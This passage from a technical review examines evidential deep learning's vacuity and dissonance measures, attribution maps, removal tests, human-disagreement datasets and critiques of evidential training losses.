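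The separate attribution maps are more useful here than the dissonance map. The parachute map highlights the parachutist and the church map highlights the statue, so a person can see why the network's prediction was uncertain. The two maps barely overlap, so the formula should give low dissonance almost everywhere. Jeong and colleagues nevertheless describe a dissonance map that highlights both objects. Stretching faint values over the full colour range could produce that effect.

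Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the method only spreads the whole image's beliefs over its pixels. The maps cannot show, for example, that a dog's face would give a belief of 0.9 on its own and its half-hidden body only 0.3. They suggest cutting the image into 50 to 100 regions and running the network on each. This would show the beliefs the network assigns to the statue alone, but it would require many more passes through the network.

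The third example is a brain scan from a set of 6,400, labelled with four stages of Alzheimer's disease. Its reported dissonance is 0.71 and its vacuity 0.37. They add up to 1.08, which is impossible because their sum cannot exceed 1. The beliefs show which number is probably wrong:

| Quantity | Reported | Implied by beliefs of 0.49 and 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Vacuity | 0.37 | 0.15 |

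The remaining two classes have a belief of 0.0, so the dissonance is consistent with the beliefs but the vacuity is not. Jeong and colleagues don't mention the discrepancy. They conclude that the scan's evidence is both conflicting and insufficient, but if the vacuity were 0.15, the main problem would be conflict between the evidence for very mild and mild dementia.

### The rotated digit

To test the maps on unfamiliar inputs, Jeong and colleagues rotated a handwritten 9 from 0 to 180 degrees. The network classified it correctly at first, then made more and more mistakes. Vacuity stayed high throughout. Dissonance peaked between 0 and 20 degrees and again at later angles, and the highlighted regions moved as the digit rotated.

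The training data included randomly rotated images as artificial OOD examples. Jeong and colleagues gave these images labels spread evenly over all the classes, to teach the network maximum uncertainty. High vacuity on a rotated digit therefore shows that the network learned to be uncertain about rotation, but not that it would react the same way to a new kind of change. Vacuity was also already high for the upright 9, so it did not clearly mark the point where the digit became unfamiliar. The dissonance peaks come from only one digit, so they are at most an illustration.

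### Removing pixels

The main quantitative test removes pixels in order of their map values, replacing them with black on MNIST and with the dataset's mean colour on colour images. It records the average fall in an output f over L steps:

AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] · Σ_{k=1..L} [f(x_0) − f(x_k)]

Here x_k is the image after k steps, and AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve. Jeong and colleagues run the test once from the highest map value down and once from the lowest up. If the map has found important pixels, the first order should have the larger AOPC. They repeat the test with two other attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The results for the dissonance map are:

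| Dataset | FullGrad, highest first | FullGrad, lowest first | Difference, FullGrad | Difference, Integrated Gradients | Difference, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| SVHN | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Imagenette | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Alzheimer's scans | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | −0.06 |

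The difference has the expected sign in 14 of the 15 cases but is often small. On CIFAR-10, removing the least conflicting pixels first had 80% of the effect of removing the most conflicting ones first. FullGrad did best on the three sets of colour photographs and poorly on the brain scans.

Jeong and colleagues say the average difference across all five datasets is 0.14 for FullGrad, 0.11 for SHAP and 0.09 for Integrated Gradients. These averages match the table only when the brain scans are excluded. With the scans included, Integrated Gradients has the highest average at 0.15, followed by FullGrad at 0.11 and SHAP at 0.08.

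The choice of images also weakens the test. Jeong and colleagues used up to 200 correctly classified images per class, choosing those with the highest belief. Such images tend to have the least conflict, since a belief of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for the other classes, which limits dissonance to about 0.2. Only 5 MNIST images and 33 brain scans had any dissonance. Of those scans, 21 showed moderate dementia, which Jeong and colleagues call clinically distinct, and none showed very mild dementia, which they call ambiguous.

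The test also may not have measured conflict. Jeong and colleagues expect a positive difference for the dissonance map because removing important pixels should lower belief, so f seems to have been belief. If so, the result is unsurprising, because the brightest pixels on the dissonance map matter to both competing classes, and removing them should lower belief in the leading class whether or not they cause conflict.

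A test that removes pixels and tracks dissonance should also report vacuity, because dissonance can fall either when the conflict is resolved or when the evidence is lost. The cat-and-dog look-alike has evidence of (49, 49). If removing pixels leaves (49, 0), the conflict is resolved in favour of the cat. If it leaves (0, 0), the network has no evidence for either class. Dissonance falls from 0.98 to 0 in both cases, but vacuity is 0.04 in the first and 1 in the second.

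### What removal tests can validate

A removal test can show that a map ranks pixels by their effect on the network better than chance only if it also removes pixels at random for comparison. Srinivas and Fleuret found that, on ImageNet, removing pixels chosen by several attribution methods changed the output about as much as removing random pixels, because blackened pixels create sharp edges that disrupt the network's output. Jeong and colleagues report no random removal, so their differences show only that pixels at one end of the ranking matter more than those at the other.

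The order in which pixels are removed also affects how attribution methods rank. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), the ranking on CIFAR-10 reversed when the test removed the least relevant pixels first. An edge detector, which does not use the network, then had one of the best scores. Jeong and colleagues subtract the score for one order from the score for the other, which combines two measurements that may favor different maps.

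Rankings also depend on what replaces the removed pixels, as Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show in *Back to the Baseline*. For a simple linear model, they prove that replacing pixels with zeros favours Integrated Gradients and some similar methods, while adding random noise favours methods based on the plain gradient. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the image close to the training distribution. This problem is worse for maps of uncertainty, since replacing pixels can make the image unfamiliar and add uncertainty that the original didn't have.

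In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested maps of uncertainty from networks with random dropout. They measured how closely different methods agreed on which samples had good removal scores. The correlation was 0.82 on a dataset of wine measurements but only 0.04 on MNIST, so they doubt that the removal test is trustworthy on MNIST.

Schiller and colleagues also tested whether the maps highlight uncertainty introduced in a known place. They inverted the colours of random patches in MNIST images, but with every method the altered patches fell in the ranking on average instead of rising. They could not tell whether the maps or the test was at fault. A similar test for dissonance could combine a cat's ears with a dog's muzzle, so that the location of the evidence for each class is known in advance. Covering the muzzle should then remove the conflict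 and leave evidence for "cat", without a large rise in vacuity.

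## Inputs on which people disagree

Researchers can create conflicting evidence by combining a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle in one image. They can also find it in ordinary photographs and sentences by asking many people to label the same input and counting the votes. If half of them call an animal a cat and half call it a dog, the picture is ambiguous regardless of a network's output.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 to make the CIFAR-10H dataset. About 51 people chose one of the ten classes for each image, giving 511,400 judgments in total. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, which is useful for studying disagreement because people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of distinct objects.

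People's votes on an image's label identify ambiguous images better than a network's mistakes do, although Hu and colleagues had to rely on mistakes. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared the votes in CIFAR-10H with the predictions of eight image classifiers. On 5,044 of the 10,000 images, people disagreed but all eight networks gave the same answer, which was wrong for only 8 of those images. A test that treated only misclassified images as ambiguous would leave out the other 5,036.

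High entropy doesn't reliably indicate ambiguity either. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, looked through the 300 MNIST test digits with the highest softmax entropy and found only 18 that might be ambiguous. Many of the others had high entropy because of the network's own limits. They point out that a network's class boundary depends on its training, while an ambiguous input would fit two classes even for a perfectly trained expert.

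Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 labels for each text item in their dataset, ChaosNLI. In the part relevant here, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second definitely true, definitely false or neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes a person gliding with a huge parachute and the second describes the person falling to safety with it. Fifty people chose "true" and fifty chose "neither".

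This part has 1,514 SNLI pairs. Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so disagreement is much more common here than in SNLI as a whole. Language networks barely beat random guessing on the pairs with the least agreement, so errors and ambiguity overlap more here than on CIFAR-10H.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of ambiguity. A single stray vote among 51 counts as disagreement, though it gives a normalised entropy of only 0.04. The average entropy over CIFAR-10H is 0.075, so many of the 5,044 images are probably only slightly ambiguous, if at all. Annotators also had to choose a class even when they couldn't make out the picture, so their disagreement can come from missing evidence as well as conflicting evidence, and the votes alone don't show which.

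### Vacuity that rises with disagreement

On the simple account, which *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* gives, an input that divides people should have high dissonance and low vacuity. In October 2026, *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* reported that vacuity itself rises with disagreement. The author, Sulc, built a network that works with belief masses in its last layers:

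1. A shared encoder turns the input into a list of features.
2. Several small output layers, called heads, each turn the features into evidence, belief masses and vacuity, as in an ordinary evidential network. The photograph classifier has three.
3. A combination rule merges the heads' opinions, two at a time, into one.

The network was trained on single labels, without the annotators' votes. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the entropy of the votes. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

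| Score | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity, Yager's rule | 0.278 | 0.346 |
| Vacuity, Dempster's rule | 0.263 | not reported |
| Softmax entropy | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.390 |

The range for softmax entropy on CIFAR-10H comes from Singh and Pakrashi's eight networks, and the other values come from Sulc. Vacuity tracks disagreement, but no better than ordinary entropy does. Sulc acknowledges this for ChaosNLI and argues that vacuity's advantage is its meaning. The correlations come from a single training run.

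Vacuity rises with disagreement, but the rise is small in absolute terms. When Sulc sorted the CIFAR-10H images into five groups by disagreement, average vacuity went from 0.008 in the lowest group to 0.043 in the highest. On ChaosNLI, it went from 0.036 in the least contested quarter to 0.076 in the most contested. Even the most contested inputs therefore have low vacuity, as the simple account predicts. Sulc does not report dissonance, so we don't know whether it rose more than vacuity did.

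### Yager's rule and Dempster's rule

Part of the explanation is the combination rule, which Yager proposed in 1987. Suppose that one head puts 0.9 of its belief on "cat" and leaves 0.1 unassigned, while another puts 0.8 on "dog" and leaves 0.2 unassigned. Both rules begin by multiplying every part of one opinion by every part of the other:

| | Dog, 0.8 | Unassigned, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat, 0.9** | 0.72, conflict | 0.18, cat |
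| **Unassigned, 0.1** | 0.08, dog | 0.02, unassigned |

Yager's rule adds the conflicting 0.72 to the unassigned mass, which gives a vacuity of 0.74. Dempster's rule, which is older, discards the conflicting mass and divides the remaining masses by their total, 0.28, so that they sum to 1 again.

In general, the conflict κ is the same sum of products that Hossain and colleagues compute for two passages. For belief masses b and b′ with vacuities u and u′, the support for class i before any adjustment is

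c_i = b_i b′_i + b_i u′ + u b′_i

Yager's rule keeps c_i as the belief and sets vacuity to u u′ + κ. Dempster's rule divides both c_i and u u′ by 1 − κ. The next table shows the results of the rules for the example above and for a second case, in which both heads give the cat-and-dog look-alike its usual belief masses of 0.49 for cat and 0.49 for dog.

| Heads | Rule | Cat | Dog | Vacuity | Dissonance |
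|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for cat, one for dog | Yager | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| One for cat, one for dog | Dempster | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Both evenly split | Yager | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Both evenly split | Dempster | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

In the second case, κ is high even though the heads agree, so Yager's rule raises vacuity from 0.02 to 0.48. This probably matters in Sulc's network, because heads that share an encoder receive the same features and tend to agree.

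Sulc's main argument for Yager's rule is that it limits the size of the derivatives used in training. Dempster's rule divides by 1 − κ, which makes them very large when heads disagree. For two heads that support different classes equally strongly, the largest derivative under Dempster's rule is 1.33 at a conflict of 0.25 and about 5,000 at 0.9998. Under Yager's rule, it never exceeds 1. To train with Dempster's rule, Sulc had to keep 1 − κ from getting too close to zero.

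Dividing out the conflict can also be correct. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) proves that Dempster's rule matches Bayes' rule when neither source leaves any mass unassigned, the sources are independent given the true class, and all classes are equally likely beforehand. If two such sources each give "cat" 80%, the correct combined probability is 94%, which is what Dempster's rule gives. But heads on a shared encoder are far from independent, so combining them this way counts much of the same evidence twice.

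A drawback of Yager's rule is that the result depends on the order of the heads. With the "cat" head from the example and two copies of the "dog" head, the final vacuity is 0.29 if the "cat" head comes first and 0.87 if it comes last. In Sulc's CIFAR-10 network, where the average conflict was only 0.022, changing the order hardly affected the output and changed no predictions.

### How much the rule explains

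Sulc attributes the link between vacuity and human disagreement to conflict between the heads, which Yager's rule adds to vacuity. This explains the size of the effect well, since average vacuity on the tenth of CIFAR-10H images that people disagreed about most was 0.044 with Yager's rule and 0.005 with Dempster's.

It explains the ranking less well, because Dempster's rule doesn't add conflict to vacuity, yet its correlation with disagreement was almost the same. Dividing by 1 − κ raises vacuity when heads conflict, but only slightly when conflict is this low. The heads trained with Dempster's rule therefore seem to have found less evidence on contested images. Some of these images may be too blurred to give people or networks much evidence for any class.

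Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, add up the evidence behind annotators' opinions, which keeps disagreement visible as dissonance, as in the earlier example of two passages with different dates. Each annotator's confidence determines how much evidence that annotator's opinion contributes. Suppose that ten people choose "cat" and ten choose "dog":

| Vacuity of each person's opinion | Evidence for each class | Combined vacuity | Combined dissonance |
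|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The votes are the same in both rows, but the people in the first row are confident and disagree, while those in the second are mostly guessing. CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI record votes without this kind of confidence rating, so neither dataset can be used to tell the two cases apart.

### Unfamiliar images in the same experiments

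Sulc also used vacuity to detect OOD images. The in-distribution images came from CIFAR-10, and the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, SVHN, three other image collections and two kinds of random noise. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven OOD sets, in percent.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 65.3 |
| Belief-function network, Yager's rule | 86.0 |
| Energy score | 86.3 |
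| Standard evidential network | 89.5 |
| Belief-function network, Dempster's rule | 91.2 |
| Five separately trained networks | 95.4 |

Yager's rule did worse than both Dempster's rule and a standard evidential network, though its results varied by several points between training runs. Yager's rule may score lower because it raises the vacuity of ambiguous familiar images, bringing it closer to that of unfamiliar images.

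High vacuity from this network can mean either that people would disagree about the image or that the image is unfamiliar, and entropy has the same ambiguity. The rule offers a way to tell these cases apart, because u u′ measures what neither head assigned and κ measures the conflict between the heads. Sulc notes that the two terms can be read separately, but the experiments use only their sum.

### Dirty-MNIST and feature density

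Softmax entropy did not reliably separate ambiguous digits from pictures of clothing in the 2021 experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues. They called their mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits Dirty-MNIST and took the clothing from Fashion-MNIST. To tell the digits from the clothing, they added a second score, the density of an image's features:

1. Train a softmax network with two constraints on its layers, so that different images keep different features and similar images keep similar ones.
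2. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of the training images' features, and the class's share π_c of the training set.
3. For a new image with features z, compute the density q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the normal distribution.
4. If the density is low, treat the image as OOD. If it is high, use softmax entropy to decide whether the image is ambiguous or clear.

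The densities of the digits and the clothing did not overlap. Density alone could not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, so the method needs both scores, much as the evidential approach needs both vacuity and dissonance. It also needs the constraints in step 1, because in two older architectures without them, the clothing had features like those of digits and the densities overlapped.

The separation also helped in active learning. When ambiguous digits outnumbered ordinary ones by 60 to 1 in the unlabelled pool, selection by density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while selection by softmax entropy never got much above 50%.

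Mukhoti and colleagues used neural networks, not people, to create and label the ambiguous digits. They generated the images by blending two digits inside a network, took the labels from the softmax outputs of other networks, and used those networks' uncertainty to decide which images to keep. Weiss and colleagues call this circular for a benchmark, because a detector similar to the one that chose the images may find them unusually easy. They built their own generator of ambiguous images and tested 16 detectors. The detectors that were best at finding ambiguous images were worse at finding OOD inputs, and vice versa.

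Researchers still use Dirty-MNIST. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) tests an evidential network on it, with Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same data to test for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Feature density performed less well on a larger scale. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, using annotators' disagreement as the standard for aleatoric uncertainty and mildly corrupted photographs as OOD inputs. The method of Mukhoti and colleagues had the lowest AUROC for detecting the corrupted images, 67.5. Splitting entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts did not help much either. The two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 in all twelve methods that allow the split, including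 two evidential ones.

Mucsányi and colleagues had more success with scores from two different methods. One score was a distance between features, which they had tuned on the same corruptions. It was the best at detecting corrupted images and was unrelated to human disagreement. Its correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network was only 0.15. But its lead over the other methods disappeared when the corruptions became slightly stronger.

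### The test that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have scored dissonance on both OOD inputs and inputs that annotators found ambiguous. In the closest experiment, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) instead used expected entropy and mutual information from five networks (*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*). Their familiar inputs were photographs of faces, each with ten votes on which of eight emotions it shows. Most of their OOD inputs were the same photographs with noise, blur or other damage.

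Each score was slightly better at its own task. Expected entropy detected the faces people disagreed about most with an AUROC of 89.7, against 86.1 for mutual information. Mutual information detected damaged faces with an average AUROC of 59.9, against 58.7 for expected entropy.

Inoshita and Ueno then mixed clean and damaged faces and set thresholds that rejected 70% of the damaged ones. A threshold on mutual information kept 18% of the ambiguous clean faces, and one on the highest class probability kept 9.8%. Rejecting 70% of all faces at random would have kept 30%, so both did worse than chance, though Inoshita and Ueno present the result as a 1.8-fold improvement. Mutual information had an AUROC of 42.4 for telling damaged faces from ambiguous ones, which means it was usually lower for the damaged faces. Mild damage may leave a face quite familiar, and severe damage may make its expression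 ambiguous, so entirely new kinds of image would be a clearer test. Mutual information did better at telling 176 pictures without faces from clean faces (an AUROC of 75.4), but most of those clean faces were not especially ambiguous.

A direct test of dissonance could use data that already exist:

1. Train an evidential network on the CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Divide the CIFAR-10H test images into a clear group, on which everyone agrees, and an ambiguous group, in which a second class gets at least a quarter of the votes.
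3. Add a group of images from unfamiliar classes, such as those in CIFAR-100.
4. Compute vacuity, dissonance, entropy, expected entropy and mutual information from the same outputs.
5. Report the AUROC of every score for each pair of groups, both with and without misclassified images.

The comparison between the ambiguous and unfamiliar groups matters most. If the simple account is right, vacuity should be higher for the unfamiliar images and dissonance higher for the ambiguous ones.

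The choice of training labels could affect the result, because single labels don't show a network which images people find ambiguous. When Peterson and colleagues trained on the votes, their networks became much less confident in wrong answers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that adjusting a network's confidence to match single voted labels leaves an average error of 4 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10H, while methods that take the ambiguity into account reduce it below 2. A second version of the test could therefore train networks on votes. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses a suitable set, CIFAR-10N, in which three people labelled each training image.

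Dissonance can also be calculated from the votes themselves, counting each vote as one unit of evidence. *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* did the same calculation with the labels of similar images. With ten classes, a 26–25 split gives a dissonance of 0.82 and a 50–1 split gives 0.03. Comparing these values with the network's dissonance for the same images would show whether the network's evidence conflicts on the images people disagree about.

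## Whether a trained network's evidence can be trusted

Counting 51 votes on an image gives 51 units of evidence, but a network computes its total from the scores in its last layer, and the training labels do not specify how large that total should be. On two graphs, the same formula for vacuity worked far worse after Zhao and colleagues removed the kernel from training. Dissonance also depends on the total, so an error in the total affects both measures.

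### How the total changes dissonance

If each of two classes has n units of evidence, vacuity is 1/(n + 1) and dissonance is n/(n + 1):

| Evidence (cat, dog) | Entropy | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10, 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 100, 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The evidence is split the same way in every row. If a network produced ten times too much evidence, the second row would become the third, and a picture with equal amounts of missing and conflicting evidence would appear to have almost only conflicting evidence.

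If training multiplied every input's evidence by the same factor, vacuity would still rank the inputs in the same order, but dissonance might not:

| Evidence | Dissonance | Dissonance with ten times the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0.750 | 0.968 |
| 80, 50 | 0.758 | 0.768 |

Dissonance is the evenness E multiplied by N/(N + K), where N is the total evidence and K is the number of classes. When N is very large for every input, this factor is close to 1 and only evenness affects the ranking of inputs. When N is smaller, it also affects the ranking, as it did when empty answer options were added in the language-model example.

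### Losses that favour too much evidence

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that training with losses like the evidential one does not make a network represent its uncertainty faithfully. A network can learn class probabilities from labels because those probabilities appear as label frequencies. A Dirichlet distribution also describes the network's uncertainty about those probabilities, which no label records.

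They reduce the problem to a coin. Suppose that a network sees the same input again and again, and half the labels are heads. With equal evidence for both sides, the squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues averages

0.5 + 0.5 / (S + 1)

where S is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. The loss falls as S grows, so unlimited evidence is best, whether the coin has landed twice or two million times. After one head and one tail, counting would give evidence of (1, 1), with vacuity and dissonance both at 0.5. The loss instead pushes vacuity towards 0 and dissonance towards 1.

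Bengs and colleagues prove the same for any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, averaged over the distribution. The average loss over a spread of probabilities is never lower than the loss at their mean, so the network cannot reduce its loss by spreading out its prediction.

Evidential methods usually add a penalty to the training loss for moving away from the flat Dirichlet distribution. Bengs and colleagues test such losses against two requirements. The first is that, as data accumulate, uncertainty should never rise on average and should fall at some point. The second is that, with unlimited data, the distribution should shrink to a single point at the true probability. They argue that a loss violates the second requirement if the penalty's weight λ is too large, and the first if λ is too small.

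Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that both proofs wrongly treat the entropy of a single point as zero, when it is minus infinity. Correcting this invalidates the claim about small weights, but the claim about large weights becomes stronger, because any positive λ stops the distribution from shrinking to a point. The penalty applies to every training example, so its influence does not fade as the dataset grows, whereas a Bayesian prior counts only once for the whole dataset.

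The simulation by Bengs and colleagues does not show this effect clearly. With a fair coin and λ = 1, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, where total ignorance is about 10 bits. It fell 1.6 bits for every tenfold increase in tosses, close to the 1.7 or so that ordinary Bayesian updating would give. The simulation therefore seems to have applied the penalty once to the whole sample instead of once per toss. Under the loss in their theorems, more tosses would not keep narrowing the distribution.

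### What sets the amount of evidence

Shen and colleagues derive the exact distribution that a large family of evidential losses leads to. The clearest case is cross-entropy with a penalty on the whole Dirichlet distribution. Write η_k for the true probability of class k given the input:

1. Averaged over the labels, the cross-entropy of a set of class probabilities p is −Σ_k η_k log p_k.
2. Divide this by λ and add the penalty. Apart from a constant, the result is the KL divergence between the network's distribution and one with density proportional to Π_k p_k^(η_k/λ).
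3. That target is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + η_k/λ.
4. The loss is therefore lowest when the evidence for class k is η_k/λ.

The total evidence is 1/λ for every familiar input, so it depends on the chosen value of λ and not on the number of training examples.

The squared-error loss has no such simple solution. Shen and colleagues also write its penalty as applying to every class, whereas the original version exempts the class on the label. But for the cat-and-dog look-alike, with half its labels "cat" and half "dog", one can calculate the best equal amounts of evidence under the original loss too:

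| Penalty weight λ | Evidence per class, original loss | Dissonance | Evidence per class, cross-entropy | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 0.96 | 50 | 0.98 |

Every row uses the same picture and labels, and collecting more labels in the same proportion would not change any of the values. Sensoy and colleagues raise λ to 1 during training, while Shen and colleagues use 0.0001 by default. Under either loss, a dissonance of 0.5 cannot be interpreted without knowing λ.

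Setting λ to one divided by the number of tosses might fix the coin example, because the cross-entropy formula would then give evidence equal to the counts of heads and tails. Bengs and colleagues consider a weight that shrinks as the sample grows, but object that someone outside the network would still control its uncertainty. For photographs, it's also unclear how many training examples should count as evidence about any one image, because a classifier rarely sees the same photograph twice.

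### Why rankings by dissonance may survive

Neither critique discusses dissonance, but the cross-entropy result has a fairly favourable implication for it. If every familiar input has total evidence 1/λ, then

vacuity = Kλ / (1 + Kλ)

dissonance = E / (1 + Kλ)

where E is now the evenness of the true class probabilities. Vacuity is the same for every familiar input and cannot rank them at all. Dissonance ranks them by how evenly their true probabilities split, and λ changes the values but not the order. An ideal network would therefore give the look-alike a higher dissonance than the clear cat at any λ.

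This also means evidential training would not improve the ranking of familiar inputs. Applying the dissonance formula to the outputs of an ordinary softmax network would produce the same order, if that network had learned the true probabilities. Real networks miss the optimum, and their evidence totals vary between familiar inputs. Dissonance's advantage over entropy in detecting errors on graphs could still come from how it treats classes that compete closely, even if the evidence totals are wrong.

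The formula doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs, because the loss is computed only on training examples. If a network trained on cats and dogs is given a picture of a car, its evidence depends on how it generalises from cats and dogs. Unless training includes substitute OOD inputs, the loss sets no target for the total evidence on such a picture or for how that evidence is split between the classes, so dissonance could be high or low.

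### What happens as training data grow

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction by training evidential networks on samples of increasing size and measuring their average mutual information on held-out familiar data. Accuracy rose with more data, but mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. The same happened with artificial points in a plane. They also found that estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although the noise in the data was the same.

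These experiments did not measure vacuity or dissonance, but mutual information follows vacuity closely on an evidential network, so vacuity on familiar inputs probably stayed nearly constant too. Total evidence would then be nearly fixed, which would limit how high dissonance could go. If the network had been counting examples, evidence for the look-alike would have grown from (1, 1) to (10, 10) and beyond as they accumulated, and its dissonance would have risen from 0.5 towards 1.

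Shi and colleagues expected uncertainty to move from vacuity to dissonance as the program collected labels. Their loss leaves out the penalty, so the formula with λ doesn't apply to it, but the coin result does. On labelled inputs, the classification term favours unlimited evidence from the start, and only the other parts of the training limit it. Vacuity can still fall when labels arrive in a new region, but how fast it falls depends on the network and its settings as well as the number of labels.

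### Good detection with arbitrary totals

Vacuity can still detect unfamiliar inputs despite this critique, because a high AUROC only requires that they receive less evidence than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues therefore regard evidential networks as OOD detectors, similar to those trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs by the energy score. On this view, the Dirichlet distribution is a convenience, and the total evidence need not measure what the network has learned.

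Two experiments support this view. In the first, on CIFAR-10, OOD detection improved each time the penalty weight was lowered, from 0.1 down to 0.0001. A smaller weight raises the target total for familiar images, which leaves more room for a gap. The second experiment replaced the usual loss with a simple squared difference between the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters and those of fixed targets. This detected both OOD and ambiguous images about as well, so the original loss does not seem to offer any special benefit.

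The choice of settings may explain some of the disagreement between published results. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, Shen and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 96.2 from a standard evidential network, and Tang and colleagues obtained 80.4. The two groups used different training settings and probably different penalty weights.

When evidence totals are large, dissonance depends almost entirely on how the evidence is split among the classes. With λ = 0.0001 and ten classes, the ideal total is 10,000 units and the factor N/(N + K) is 0.999. An unfamiliar image with a hundredth of that evidence still has a factor of 0.91. Vacuity would easily separate this image from one with the ideal total (0.09 against 0.001), but their dissonance would differ little unless their evidence were split differently. A setting that improves vacuity as an OOD score can therefore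 make dissonance behave much like the same formula applied to softmax probabilities.

### Learning the total from many networks

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the use of a single trained network. Uncertainty due to limited data should reflect how much the predictions would change with different data. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) therefore defines a reference distribution as the distribution of predictions for an input across classifiers, each trained on a newly drawn training set of the same size. For any source of data, there is some penalty weight at which the evidential network's distribution differs from this reference.

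Nobody can draw fresh training sets indefinitely, so Shen and colleagues approximate the process with a method called Bootstrap Distillation:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each with 80% of the examples.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset.
3. Record the 100 sets of class probabilities for every training input.
4. Train one network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits them.

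The last network learns from a collection of probabilities, so the objections to learning uncertainty from labels don't rule out this approach. Its mutual information fell steadily towards zero as training data increased. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its AUROC averaged 94.9 over four unfamiliar sets, against 92.9 for a standard evidential network. An older method that fits 100 networks with different random starting points averaged 75.7 on CIFAR-100, where the standard network averaged 66.9. The last network needs only one pass per input, but producing it requires training 100 extra networks.

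The total evidence would then reflect how closely the classifiers agree. High dissonance would mean that they agree a picture is ambiguous, and high vacuity would mean that they disagree about it. Suppose that the 100 classifiers give the look-alike an average "cat" probability of 50%. If their predictions have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, matching the mean and spread gives about 48.5 units of evidence per class and a dissonance of 0.98. If the standard deviation is 25 points, it gives only 0.5 units per class, with a dissonance of 0.33 and a vacuity of 0.67.

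One remaining problem is that the dissonance formula cannot use negative evidence. A standard deviation above about 29 points corresponds to Dirichlet parameters below 1, and subtracting one from them makes the evidence negative. Shen and colleagues did not calculate dissonance, so they did not need to handle this case.

### Changing the prior weight

A cheaper repair concerns the prior weight. Chen, Gao and Xu, in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), treat it as a setting to tune instead of fixing it at the number of classes, and they simplify the loss. If W is the new weight, then

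vacuity = W / (N + W)

dissonance = E · N / (N + W)

With the evidence fixed, halving W has the same effect on both scores as doubling all the evidence. If W is the same for every input, tuning it after training can change how inputs rank by dissonance but not by vacuity. Choosing W for its OOD results therefore also changes the dissonance score, and whoever chooses it may not check whether that score still detects errors.

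In practice the weight is present during training, so it also changes the evidence. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, this method raised AUROC from the standard network's 80.4 to 90.9 on SVHN, and from 82.6 to 87.4 on CIFAR-100. The simplified loss may account for part of the gain. In EviNet, changing only the weight brought little improvement.

Tang and colleagues defend the usual weight with a theorem. It gives an upper limit on a network's average loss on new data, and this limit rises with the prior weight. They also require the prior to add at least one to every class, so the weight can't be lower than the number of classes. The theorem favours the usual weight over larger ones, but the constraint, not the theorem, excludes smaller ones. A low loss also doesn't guarantee that vacuity and dissonance are meaningful.

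### Variational training and capped evidence

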